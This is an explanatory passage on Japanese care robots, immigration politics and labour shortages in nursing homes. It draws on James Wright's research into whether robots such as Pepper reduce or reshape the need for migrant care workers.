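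Japanese voters who want fewer foreign workers have a reason to favour care robots, because the more visible alternative to a robot in a nursing home there is often a worker from Vietnam or Indonesia. Subsidised robots may therefore win support from people with little interest in the technology, and an aide who objects to a lifting machine may find few allies among politicians who want to limit immigration. The American nationalists who have joined the backlash against AI, by contrast, see the technology as a threat to their supporters' jobs.

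Robots may not reduce the need for migrants, though. Japanese nursing homes with more robots employed slightly more staff. James Wright, the anthropologist who studied the Sakura home, argued in *Robots vs Migrants?* (2019) that machines could even make it easier to employ foreign workers. If Pepper leads the singing and exercises in Japanese, for example, the aide beside it needs to speak less of the language. Employers might then treat her work as less skilled and pay her less.

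Displaced Japanese office workers could in theory fill care vacancies. In 2024 care employers advertised about four jobs for every applicant, while general office work attracted about three applicants for every job. People preferred competing for desk jobs to taking care jobs even before AI had much effect on office hiring.
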